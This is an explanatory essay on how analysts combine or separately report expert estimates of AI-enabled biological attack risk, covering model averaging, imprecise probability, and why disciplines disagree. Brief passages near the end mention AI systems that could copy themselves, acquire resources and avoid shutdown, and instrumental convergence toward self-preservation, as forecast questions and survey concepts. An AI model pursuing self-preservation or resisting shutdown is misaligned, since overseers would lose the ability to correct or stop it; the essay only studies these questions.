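Suppose two machine learning researchers answer only the question about useful help, with 0.8 and 0.2, and two biologists answer only the question about success, with 0.2 and 0.02. Each run has to combine two people's answers, and the data don't show which answers belong together. Pairing high with high and low with low gives an average of 8.2%, pairing high with low gives 2.8%, and pairing at random gives 5.5%. Adding more experts who each answer only one question wouldn't help to choose between these results.

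If the analyst asks everyone to estimate every node, each account will contain guesses about the other discipline's subject. The biologists' 0.2 for useful help may reflect unfamiliarity with recent AI systems more than a theory about laboratory skill. Whole-model pooling would preserve this guess along with the biologists' expert judgement about success. The analyst may do better to describe a few concrete kinds of help and ask the biologists how likely an attempt is to succeed with each. The machine learning researchers can then estimate how likely each kind is, and the analyst can combine the answers without guessing which ones belong together.

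That amounts to building one larger model from both disciplines' knowledge. Computer scientists have studied when this is possible for causal models, which describe how changing one variable affects others. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) merges experts' models even when they contain different variables. Its key step is defining when two models are compatible. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) extends the approach to experts who disagree because each knows one part of the problem in more detail. It also cites a 2014 proof by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no procedure for combining causal models can satisfy all of a certain list of desirable properties.

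An analyst should check whether the disciplines' accounts are compatible before treating them as rivals. If they differ only because one discipline counts textbook answers as useful help and the other doesn't, a merged model with a separate node for the kind of help can represent both. If they disagree about whether good coaching can replace hands-on skill, merging won't settle the disagreement, so it makes sense to run a separate model for each account.

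### The case for several models

Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe seem to have preferred several risk models to a single unified one. One reason is that different questions need different models. A model for judging whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit should be clearest near that limit, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent the steps the safeguards would interrupt.

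The other reason is uncertainty about the structure of the models. Jackson and colleagues suggest maintaining an ensemble, a set of models with somewhat different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If the models agree, we can be more confident in the result, provided they don't all rely on the same evidence. If they disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

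Jackson and colleagues add that agreement on the ranking of interventions may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage but both rank intervention A above B, and B above C.

This kind of agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying the probabilities in a simple chain can guarantee it. Suppose an analyst assumes that safeguards on AI systems halve the chance of useful help, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA cuts the chance of success by a quarter. Safeguards then halve the total risk under both accounts and screening cuts it by a quarter, so both accounts must rank safeguards first. Agreement is informative only if each discipline also estimates how well the interventions work. Biologists, for example, might think screening would cut the chance of success by three quarters, and would then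 rank it first.

Jackson and colleagues leave open how to combine the models' outputs and how to explain the disagreements to policymakers, and list both as research priorities.

### Bayesian model averaging

One established way to set the weights is Bayesian model averaging. The analyst gives each model a prior probability and updates it according to how well the model predicted the data:

new weight of a model ∝ prior probability of the model × probability of the data according to the model

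The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, and the combined estimate is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the raw set of models.

Weather forecasters can check their models against new data every day, but the large attacks that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. A year without an attack is evidence, but it does little to distinguish between models that both give an attack a low probability. The table starts with two models that are equally likely to be right and shows how the probability of the more pessimistic one falls if no attack occurs.

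| Annual probabilities under the two accounts | Weight of the higher one after 1 year | After 10 years | Years until it falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 0.4% | 46% | 15% | about 17 |
| 5% and 0.2% | 49% | 38% | about 60 |
| 0.2% and 0.02% | 50% | 50% | about 1,600 |

The first row shows the two-node totals, and the second shows the estimates from the sixteen-expert panel. Even these waiting times are too optimistic, because AI systems and defences change so fast that a year without an attack is weak evidence about the next one. A single attack would be much stronger evidence, raising the weight of the 16% account from 50% to about 98%, but the model is meant to help prevent that attack.

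Until such data exist, the weights will stay close to the prior probabilities, which someone has to choose. Equal priors are no more neutral than equal votes per discipline. If the analyst adds a second, almost identical version of the biologists' account, equal priors raise the weight on the biologists' view from half to two thirds.

Evidence about individual nodes may be easier to get. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of a risk model with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI assistance. Suppose twenty novices with AI assistance attempt a harmless laboratory task that experts in both disciplines have agreed beforehand is a fair substitute for the second node. The machine learning account predicts that 20% will succeed, and the biologists' account predicts 2%. If nobody succeeds, the machine learning account's weight falls from 50% to about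 2%. If three succeed, it rises to about 97%.

A small experiment could therefore do more to separate the accounts than decades without an attack. But this depends heavily on both disciplines accepting the task as a fair substitute for a real attack. If three novices succeed, a biologist can reply that a real attack requires harder techniques or secrecy. If none do, a machine learning researcher can reply that the AI system is already out of date. These replies are less convincing if both disciplines accepted the task in advance, although some may still be correct.

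### When every account is wrong

Bayesian model averaging divides all the weight among the models in the set, even if none of them is correct. Suppose the machine learning researchers are right about useful help and the biologists are right about success, so the true probability is 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6% a year. Over a very long record, the weights would converge on the biologists' account, because their 0.4% fits the data better than the machine learning researchers' 16%, and the analyst would become almost certain of an estimate that is a quarter of the true risk.

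The invented answers can be combined into four accounts, two of which nobody on the panel holds:

| Useful help | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers' answer | Machine learning researchers' answer | 16% |
| Biologists' answer | Machine learning researchers' answer | 4% |
| Machine learning researchers' answer | Biologists' answer | 1.6% |
| Biologists' answer | Biologists' answer | 0.4% |

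The average of all four is 5.5%, the same as averaging node by node. Node-by-node averaging is therefore equivalent to mixing whole models with half of the weight on the two hybrids. This equivalence is the best defence of the method. The hybrids deserve as much weight as the accounts people actually hold if the disciplines' errors at different nodes are unrelated, but very little if both of a discipline's answers follow from one belief, such as that hands-on skill is decisive. The analyst can find out which is closer to the truth by asking experts whether they would change their answer to the second node if they learned they were wrong about the first.

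Another option is to leave some of the weight unassigned. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and recommends reporting two numbers. Belief is how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus how far the evidence counts against it. If one side of a die is known to show a star, two sides are known not to, and the other three are hidden, the belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6.

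In the two-node model, an analyst might judge that the evidence gives 20% support to the machine learning account and 30% to the biologists', with the remaining 50% undecided between them. The probability of the machine learning account could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the combined estimate anywhere from 3.5% to 11.3%. This range is more honest than a precise weight that no evidence supports, but it still assumes that one of the two accounts is right.

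### Splitting the uncertainty

Once each discipline has its own run, the analyst can measure how much of the overall uncertainty comes from the disagreement between disciplines. The rule for the variance of a linear pool also applies to disciplines. If discipline k has weight w_k, mean m_k and variance v_k, and m is the overall mean, then:

total variance = Σ w_k v_k + Σ w_k (m_k − m)²

The first sum is the variance within disciplines and the second is the variance between them. The two totals of 16% and 0.4% are −1.66 and −5.52 in log-odds, so with equal weights the variance between disciplines is 3.7. If the runs within each discipline have a standard deviation of 1, the variance within disciplines is 1, and the disagreement between disciplines accounts for 79% of the total variance.

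That share depends on the weights as well as the answers. If the machine learning account has a probability of only 10%, the share falls to 57%, although neither discipline's answer has changed. An analyst who reports the share should also give the weights.

The split helps decide what to do next. As in the hierarchical model, recruiting more experts from the same disciplines reduces only the variance within disciplines. Reducing the variance between disciplines requires evidence about which account is right, such as the laboratory trial.

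The analyst can also work out which node contributes most to the gap. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the contributions of the nodes add up. Murray and colleagues use this to calculate how much each part of a cyberattack contributes to the increase in risk from AI, and the same calculation works for a gap between disciplines. The fortyfold gap in the invented model has a natural logarithm of 3.69. The fourfold gap over useful help contributes 1.39, and the tenfold gap over success contributes 2.30. About 62% of the disagreement is therefore about whether attempts succeed once attackers have useful help, so that node is the better one to study first if both would cost the same to test.

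## Reporting each discipline's estimate separately

The methods described so far all produce one number. An analyst can instead publish an estimate for each discipline and leave any combining to the reader. Much of the argument about this comes from a single issue of *Climatic Change*, which contained two editorials, Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (1996) and Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates* (1996), along with a sea-level projection that combined the views of twenty experts.

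### A dispute about sea-level rise

In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, Titus and Narayanan wanted to give coastal engineers a usable probability distribution. They built a model with 35 uncertain parameters, chose a distribution for each from the literature, and sent the draft to climate scientists and glaciologists. Each reviewer could replace the distributions in their own field. The twenty reviewers included climatologists who expected hardly any warming and glaciologists who thought the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. Other recent assessments had left out both groups.

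Nearly all the reviewers gave values only for the processes they had studied, so their answers didn't add up to complete projections. One climate scientist's assumptions could be combined with eight sets of Antarctic assumptions and four sets of precipitation assumptions, which makes 32 projections from one climate scientist and about 200 overall. Titus and Narayanan combined these projections with equal weights. Each simulation took all its climate values from one reviewer, all its Antarctic values from another and all its precipitation values from a third, which preserved what they call the reviewers' "consistent visions". They estimated a 50% chance that climate change would raise sea level by more than 34 cm by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would raise it by more than a metre.

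Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor at Stanford University, was one of the journal's three referees for the study. Titus and Narayanan report that she advised against publishing it unless they removed the combined result. She thought they should have gone back to the experts for more rounds before combining their estimates. Some differences would remain, but she did not think it appropriate to resolve them by weighting and averaging, especially with equal weights. She thought weights should be applied to models and parameter values rather than to people's opinions, and that the result depended too much on who was on the panel. In her view, after enough rounds, the analysts should either have specified the distributions themselves or reported each expert's results separately.

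Paté-Cornell was therefore willing to accept a single distribution if the analysts took responsibility for it. She objected to a number that nobody had judged to be right and that one more reviewer could change.

Titus and Narayanan conceded that their result depended on the panel, but replied that anyone who weights models must decide, at least implicitly, how much each reviewer's opinion counts. This is arithmetically correct, but an analyst can defend a model's weight with evidence about the model, such as a laboratory trial, while a headcount of reviewers only reflects who accepted the invitation.

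A second referee also thought the combined result was inappropriate. The editor allowed it on the condition that the paper discuss the disagreement and keep all combinations of opinions in a separate section. Readers therefore saw the individual reviewers' assumptions before the combined projection.

### When to combine and when to refuse

Keith regards difficulty in combining experts' opinions as a "warning flag" that the analyst should look for a different kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula. Keith argues that people too often analyse climate policy as if for a "benevolent world dictator" who will weigh all the costs and benefits at once. That requires a single calculation covering the whole problem, which has to rely on combined opinions. More limited analyses can be more robust and usually suit their real audience better.

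The same is often true of AI-enabled attacks. A company that sells synthetic DNA can decide how to screen its orders without knowing the annual probability of an AI-enabled epidemic. It mainly needs to know which steps of an attack depend on ordered DNA, and biologists can answer that largely on their own. But Keith's advice doesn't help a regulator who has set a limit on total risk, because checking whether a system meets it requires an end-to-end estimate.

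Keith and Granger Morgan later worked with several others on a 2009 guide to scientific uncertainty for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), which gives a more practical condition. If the experts' distributions overlap a lot, the choice of weights and formula makes little difference. If some overlap little, as when experts belong to rival schools of thought, it is often best to run the analysis separately for each school. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, gives similar advice and adds that large differences between experts can be useful because they may reveal such schools.

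The CCSP guide's reason for reporting estimates separately is that consulting experts is unlike drawing a random sample to estimate a true value. One expert with an unusual view may be right and all the others wrong. So if twelve experts hold one view and four hold another, that split is not evidence that the majority view has a 75% chance of being correct.

We can calculate the overlap for the invented panel of twelve biosecurity scientists who say 0.2% and four machine learning researchers who say 5%. For two bell curves of the same width, the area they share is:

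overlap = 2Φ(−d / 2s)

Here d is the distance between their centres, s is their standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The groups are 3.27 apart in log-odds. If each expert's curve has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the overlap is 4%. The four pooling methods (linear or log-odds, with equal votes per person or per discipline) give results between 0.45% and 2.6%, a factor of almost six. If the groups' odds differed by a factor of three, so that the machine learning researchers said 0.6%, the overlap would be 49%. The same four methods would then give results between 0.26% and 0.40%, and few decisions would depend on which one the analyst chose. The guide sets no cut-off for how much overlap is enough.

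Speaking for himself in 2014, Morgan was more reluctant to combine experts' distributions. He thought it generally better to show the range of expert judgement, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts rely on very different models of the science. He also said analysts should definitely not combine distributions if the result will be an input to a nonlinear model, whose output does not change in proportion to its input.

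A simple nonlinear calculation turns an annual probability p into the probability of at least one attack in twenty years, assuming that p stays constant and the years are independent:

P(at least one attack in 20 years) = 1 − (1 − p)^20

Over twenty years, the biosecurity scientists' annual estimate of 0.2% becomes 3.9%, and the machine learning researchers' 5% becomes 64%. Averaging these two results, weighting each person equally, gives 19%. Pooling the annual estimates into 1.4% first and then applying the formula gives 25%. The second calculation assumes an independent 1.4% risk each year, but if one of the two groups is right, the risk is either low in all twenty years or high in all of them.

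This is an argument against combining too early, but it leaves open whether to combine the final results. An earlier paper, Morgan (2003), *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, allows this when an analyst can list all the possible models and run each one separately. If there is no basis for assigning probabilities to the models, the analyst can still give bounds on the outcome. If nobody can list the models, order-of-magnitude reasoning may still provide bounds. Titus and Narayanan combined results only at the end, but they based their weights on the number of reviewers rather than on a judgement of how likely each account was to be right.

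### What readers do with separate numbers

The most practical objection to separate reporting is that readers will combine the numbers anyway. Titus and Narayanan had seen this happen with earlier sea-level reports, which gave low, medium and high scenarios without probabilities. Coastal engineers were reluctant to guess the probabilities, and agencies mostly planned for the medium scenario, in effect giving it a probability of 100%. Some economists assumed probabilities from 5% to 25% for the high scenario.

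A reader who sees estimates of 0.2% and 5% will probably settle on about 2.6%, the midpoint. That weights the disciplines equally, a choice the analyst declined to make and the reader may not notice making. Readers can also get the arithmetic wrong. Titus and Narayanan point out that, apart from the mean, values from separate distributions can't simply be averaged.

In the invented panel, each group's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, so the biosecurity scientists' 95% range is 0.04% to 1.0% and the machine learning researchers' is 1.1% to 20%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of about 0.6% to 11%, which excludes the biosecurity scientists' best guess. Correctly mixing the two distributions with equal weight gives a 95% range of about 0.05% to 16%. An analyst who has the full distributions can calculate this in seconds, but a reader with only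 the published ranges would have to reconstruct the distributions first.

Estimates from small groups are also noisy. Suppose, as in the hierarchical model, that individuals vary around their field's typical view with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. An average of 5% from four machine learning researchers then has a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 12%. The biosecurity scientists' average of 0.2% has a narrower interval, 0.11% to 0.35%, because there are twelve of them. Without the group sizes, the two averages look equally reliable. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* cites practitioners who want at least six experts on a panel and think the benefit of adding more starts to fall after twelve. If each discipline's estimate will be used on its own, it seems reasonable to want at least six experts from each.

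The hierarchical model can make a small group's estimate more stable by moving it towards the overall mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 between fields, it would change the four researchers' 5% to 4.3% and a lone researcher's 5% to 2.8%, a figure nobody on the panel gave. A report that uses adjusted figures should therefore print the original answers too.

Separate figures also make selective quotation easy. A campaign group can cite 5% and an AI company 0.2%, and both will be quoting the report accurately. Publishing only a combined figure mostly hides this problem, because whoever chooses the formula can still get anything from 0.45% to 2.6%. Putting both figures in the same sentence of the summary makes it a little harder to quote one without the other.

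Finally, the next step in a calculation may need a single input. Titus and Narayanan give the example of a dike, which can have only one height. They add that without the combined result, their readers would have had 200 distributions, or ten or twenty if someone could pick representative ones, and each reader would have had to run a new simulation to combine them properly.

This reply is strong for their study but weaker for a panel with two disciplines. If each discipline answers every node, there are only two results, and an analyst can run any later model once for each. The number of results grows quickly only when different people answer different nodes. For example, three nodes with five specialists each would give 125 combinations.

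Some methods need a single distribution from the start. A Bayesian analysis of a clinical trial, for example, begins with a prior for how well the treatment works. Laura Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on getting such priors from experts and found ten ways of combining the answers. They warn that for rare diseases, where even experts have seen few patients, the combined prior may contain relatively little information. The analyst can always produce a single prior, but it may be too vague to be much use.

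### Probabilities without weights

Imprecise probability is a formal way to keep the estimates separate. It represents the state of opinion as a set of probabilities with no weights attached. The lowest probability that any member of the set gives an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability:

lower P(A) = min over k of P_k(A), and upper P(A) = max over k of P_k(A)

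Here P_k is the view of discipline k. For the invented panel, the lower probability of an attack in a given year is 0.2% and the upper probability is 5%, so the probability of no attack lies between 95% and 99.8%. Analysts can also ask experts for bounds directly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* says that most elicitation methods can be adapted for this.

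An analyst can draw any conclusion that holds for every estimate in the set. If the estimates of an attack's annual probability range from 0.2% to 5% and an attack would cost $100 billion, the expected annual loss is between $200 million and $5 billion. If both disciplines agree that a safeguard would halve the probability, the analyst can conclude that it lowers the risk, even though the range with it (0.1% to 2.5%) overlaps the range without it. Comparing only the two ranges would hide this, so the analyst has to compare the options under each discipline's estimate and then check whether the results agree.

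The set does not show which values inside the range are more likely, so it gives no reason to prefer the midpoint. "0.2% to 5%" is not a confidence interval, which is easy to forget because it looks like the intervals scientists usually publish. The true risk could be outside the range if both disciplines are wrong.

Here, too, the analyst needs to keep each discipline's answers together when a model has several nodes. In one version of the two-node model, machine learning researchers say 0.8 for useful help and 0.02 for success, while biologists say 0.2 for both. Multiplying each discipline's answers gives 1.6% for the machine learning researchers and 4% for the biologists. If the analyst records only a range for each node, 0.2 to 0.8 for useful help and 0.02 to 0.2 for success, the product can be anywhere from 0.4% to 16%. This range is much wider because its endpoints come from combinations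 of answers that neither discipline believes.

The lack of weights also makes the range sensitive to extreme estimates. Adding an expert can move an average in either direction, but it can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. If a single new panellist says 50%, the upper probability rises from 5% to 50%, however many others disagree. Analysts can limit this by using one summary figure per discipline, but they then have to pool estimates within each discipline.

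The set also responds slowly to new evidence. Under Bayesian model averaging, a long period without an attack gradually lowers the weight of the pessimistic account. A set has no weights to lower, so an account that implies a 16% annual risk would still define the upper bound after eighteen years without an attack, even though it implied only about a 4% chance of such a record. To narrow the range, the analyst needs a separate rule for discarding accounts whose predictions have been poor, and choosing that rule requires some of the judgement that the set was supposed to avoid.

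The CCSP guide raises a more basic objection to putting ranges on probabilities. A probability already expresses uncertainty, and people who put a range around it often imagine that there is a "true" probability, as there is a true value for last year's rainfall. This is a fair criticism of a range meant to contain the true probability. It applies less to a report that biosecurity scientists say 0.2% and machine learning researchers say 5%, because that only describes what each group believes.

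The guide makes an exception for ranges that show how much an expert knows. Two people may both give an event a probability of 0.3 when one has studied it for years and the other hardly at all. The first should give a narrow range and the second a wide one, because new information would change the second person's mind more easily. This could matter for a mixed panel, where a biologist and a machine learning researcher may give the same number for a node that only one of them understands.

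### Setting out the invented panel's results

A report that gives each discipline's estimate separately needs enough detail for readers to see why the groups differ and how firm each figure is. The table gives this detail for the invented panel, using invented reasons and assuming that the organiser invited twenty people from each field.

| | Biosecurity scientists | Machine learning researchers |
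|---|---|---|
| Invited / took part | 20 / 12 | 20 / 4 |
| Median annual probability | 0.2% | 5% |
| Lowest to highest best guess | all 0.2% | all 5% |
| Typical expert's own 95% range | 0.04% to 1.0% | 1.1% to 20% |
| Main reason | Laboratory work needs hands-on skill that text cannot teach | AI systems can coach novices through most laboratory problems |
| Evidence that would change their view | Novices with AI succeed at an agreed laboratory task | Novices with AI fail at that task |

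Below the table, the report can add a combined figure for readers who need one: "Averaging the two medians, with half the weight on each discipline, gives 2.6%. With equal weight on each expert, the average is 1.4%." Stating the weighting rule lets readers substitute their own, and giving a second result shows how much the rule matters. The analyst should choose the main rule before seeing the experts' answers.

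The table has separate rows for the spread of best guesses and for the experts' own ranges because they measure different things. Here, experts within each field give the same best guess, so the spread is zero, but their own ranges cover a factor of roughly twenty. If a report labels either one just "range", readers have to guess which it is.

With larger or more divided groups, a chart of individual answers would work better than a summary. Morgan (2003) shows one for climate scientists' estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Each scientist has a row with a box for the middle half of their distribution, a line extending to the most extreme values they thought possible, and marks for the mean and median. Sorting rows like these by discipline would make a split visible and also show any biologist who agreed with the machine learning researchers.

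Detailed reporting can conflict with anonymity. According to the CCSP guide, studies usually publish their experts' names but don't link them to answers, to reduce the effect of peer pressure on estimates of extreme values. If only one machine learning researcher takes part, publishing that discipline's median reveals the researcher's answer. For very small groups, the organiser needs either the experts' permission to publish or more participants.

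Nobody knows which format readers understand best. *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea level assessment* reviews how the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has presented quantified uncertainty and disagreement between projections. It notes that research evaluating these approaches is limited and unsystematic, even after several decades of sea-level projections. An organiser could show a draft to a few policymakers and ask what probability they took from it.

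### What AI surveys publish by group

Recent AI risk surveys publish some results by group, but the groups are rarely disciplines. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks gave separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. These show that the public was less worried than the other two groups, but not whether the computer scientists among the experts were more worried than the economists.

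The summary of the institute's 2025 study of biological risk described the superforecasters' results only as similar to the experts'. Results described as "similar" could differ by a factor of two, which would matter to anyone comparing the estimate with a risk limit. Including the superforecasters' median would have taken one more line.

Saeri and colleagues published averages for their whole panel, and a policymaker could mistake a narrow confidence interval around such an average for agreement among the experts. SaferAI's small malware pilot used the most useful format for checking for a split, listing each expert's estimates and discussion group. If it had also listed each expert's field, readers could have tested for a disciplinary split themselves.

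## What the disciplines disagree about

Which of the four responses makes sense depends partly on why the disciplines gave different answers. They may have different information, read the question differently, or have different accounts of how the harm comes about. Selection may also cause the split, if people with certain views were more likely to become experts in one field or to join the panel. More than one of these causes can apply, and each has its own remedy. Before looking for a cause, the analyst should use the permutation test described earlier to check whether chance could explain the split.

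### Four causes and their remedies

Differences in information are the easiest to fix. Experts who underestimate current AI systems, as most participants in the 2025 study of biological risk did, would presumably change their answers after seeing recent test results. Murray and colleagues give their experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases along with the questions.

Averaging estimates can't replace sharing evidence, because the right estimate after sharing may lie outside the range of the original ones. Suppose everyone on the invented panel of sixteen would have put the annual risk at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, before seeing any evidence. The machine learning researchers then saw a result that multiplied their odds by about 53, raising their estimate to 5%. The biosecurity scientists saw a different result that doubled their odds, raising their estimate to 0.2%. If the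 two results are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the starting odds by about 105 and estimate 9.5%, which is higher than any of the panel's estimates.

Now suppose everyone had started at 1.0%. The researchers' evidence must then have raised the odds about fivefold and the scientists' evidence lowered them about fivefold, so the two cancel and the shared answer is 1.0%. The panel's estimates are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't work out the right answer from them and has to get the experts to exchange evidence and answer again. Any differences that remain are more likely to be ordinary scatter, which makes pooling everyone equally easier to defend.

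If the groups read the question differently, the analyst shouldn't combine their numbers until the question is worded more clearly. In the earlier example, machine learning researchers and biologists agreed on what help attackers would get from AI and disagreed only on whether textbook-style answers counted as useful.

Different causal accounts are harder to deal with. Two experts can read the same papers, understand the question the same way, and still disagree about whether written coaching can replace hands-on skill. Discussion may not help much unless it leads to a test of the two accounts. Until such a test is done, the analyst has good reason to model each account separately or to report the results separately.

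Selection can distort the panel even when each discipline has a fair share of the weight, because the people chosen may not be typical of their discipline. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 1.6 among AI safety researchers, 3.3 among academic AI researchers and 3.6 among industry staff. An organiser who fills the machine learning seats with safety researchers will probably get much higher risk estimates than one who invites academic AI researchers.

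The remedy is to correct the sample by recruiting more widely or by weighting each group by its share of the field. If safety researchers make up a tenth of the field and estimate the risk at 5%, while everyone else estimates it at 0.5%, the weighted average is 0.95%. Reweighting only works if the panel includes some people in the field who don't work on safety.

Reweighting can't correct for how people choose their field. Someone who already thinks engineered pandemics are likely may go into biosecurity for that reason, so even a survey of everyone in the field would partly reflect views that people held before they joined. An organiser could ask students for estimates at the start of their training and again a few years later, to see how much their views change as they gain expertise.

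### Finding the cause

An analyst can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Compare the experts' written reasons.
2. Ask for estimates node by node, to find where the gap is.
3. Ask each group for estimates on the assumption that the other group's main premise is true.
4. Share the evidence, fix the wording, and ask everyone again.

The experts' written reasons may show that the split is not really between disciplines. Biosecurity experts disagree among themselves about AI. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen of them anonymously for *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* One said that AI may greatly accelerate biological risk, while another doubted that it was as big a deal in biosecurity as in other areas. If machine learning researchers divide along the same lines, it makes more sense to group people by their reasons than by their discipline.

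For the second step, the analyst can compare the groups' answers as ratios. In the two-node model, the answers differ by a factor of 4 at the first node (0.8 against 0.2) and a factor of 10 at the second (0.2 against 0.02). If the biologists adopted the machine learning researchers' answer at the first node, their total would rise from 0.4% to 1.6%. If they instead adopted the researchers' answer at the second node, it would rise to 4%, so the second node contributes more to the disagreement.

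A change of definition can move the gap from one node to another, however. Suppose the analyst defines useful help to include textbook answers. The biologists now also say 0.8 at the first node, and the gap there disappears. But their answer at the second node falls, because most of the attackers who get help now have only textbook answers. With the earlier figures (a 20% chance of coaching, which gives 2% success, and a 60% chance of textbook answers, which give 0.2%), their average is:

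(0.2 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.2%) / 0.8 = 0.65%

The machine learning researchers had been counting textbook answers from the start, so their estimate stays at 20%. The gap is now 31-fold both at the second node and between the totals (16% against 0.52%). The apparent fourfold disagreement about AI systems came entirely from a difference in wording, and fixing it narrowed the overall gap only from 40-fold to 31-fold. The analyst should therefore settle the definitions before deciding which node to study.

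The third step separates disagreement about whether a premise is true from disagreement about what follows if it is. For any premise:

total risk = P(premise) × risk if true + (1 − P(premise)) × risk if false

One premise is that written coaching can replace hands-on practice. The table gives two invented sets of answers, either of which would give the biologists a total of 0.4%.

| | Probability that the premise is true | Risk if true | Risk if false | Total |
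|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 90% | 17.8% | 0.04% | 16% |
| Biologists, version A | 2% | 17.8% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Biologists, version B | 50% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

In version A, the groups disagree only about the premise, so a laboratory trial that settled it would bring them to the same estimate. In version B, a trial that confirmed the premise would still leave a 25-fold gap between their estimates. The biologists must have another reason for expecting attacks to fail, such as the difficulty of getting materials, and the analyst should ask them about it before paying for a trial.

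### What arguments about AI risk turn on

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong applied something like the first step to public debate. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers and other guests, and to sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved the others.

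On existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. This suggests that sharing information would settle a minority of these disputes, and that most need research on causes or time to see whether the forecasts come true.

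Some of the apparent disagreements weren't real. The language models classified 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk as contradictory. For AI's effects on human relationships, the figure was only 26%, so most of those pairs were different claims that one person could believe at the same time.

Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But extracting an argument is probably easier than judging why two arguments conflict, and people's public arguments may not be their real reasons. Differences in factual knowledge may also matter more on a panel about attacks, because a virologist and a programmer know different facts, whereas podcast guests who debate existential risk mostly know the same things about AI.

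Field's survey gives more support to the view that experts disagree because they have different information. Of the AI experts who answered, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

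The same pattern could come from selection, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may resist. A survey taken at one time can't show whether people learned the concepts before or after adopting their view.

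Conditional questions can help narrow down why experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists and AI experts forecast the US economy under different rates of AI progress. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, and 38 superforecasters. A breakdown of the variance suggests that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. If disagreement about attacks works the same way, telling biologists more about AI progress would leave most of it unresolved. But the breakdown covers disagreement among all the experts, so it doesn't show what divides economists from AI specialists.

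### An eight-week attempt to explain the gap

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI.

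The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with an opponent in which each person summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

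The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap.

Expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the most useful questions for resolving it was whether an evaluation organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

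| Median estimates | Probability of the finding | Catastrophe risk if it happens | Catastrophe risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

These medians come from different people, so calculations with them are rough. But if the sceptics accepted the concerned group's 25% for the finding and kept their own estimates of what would follow, their total would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, which is about one-seventieth of the concerned group's total. The groups therefore resemble version B of the invented table, in which most of the disagreement is about what follows from the premise.

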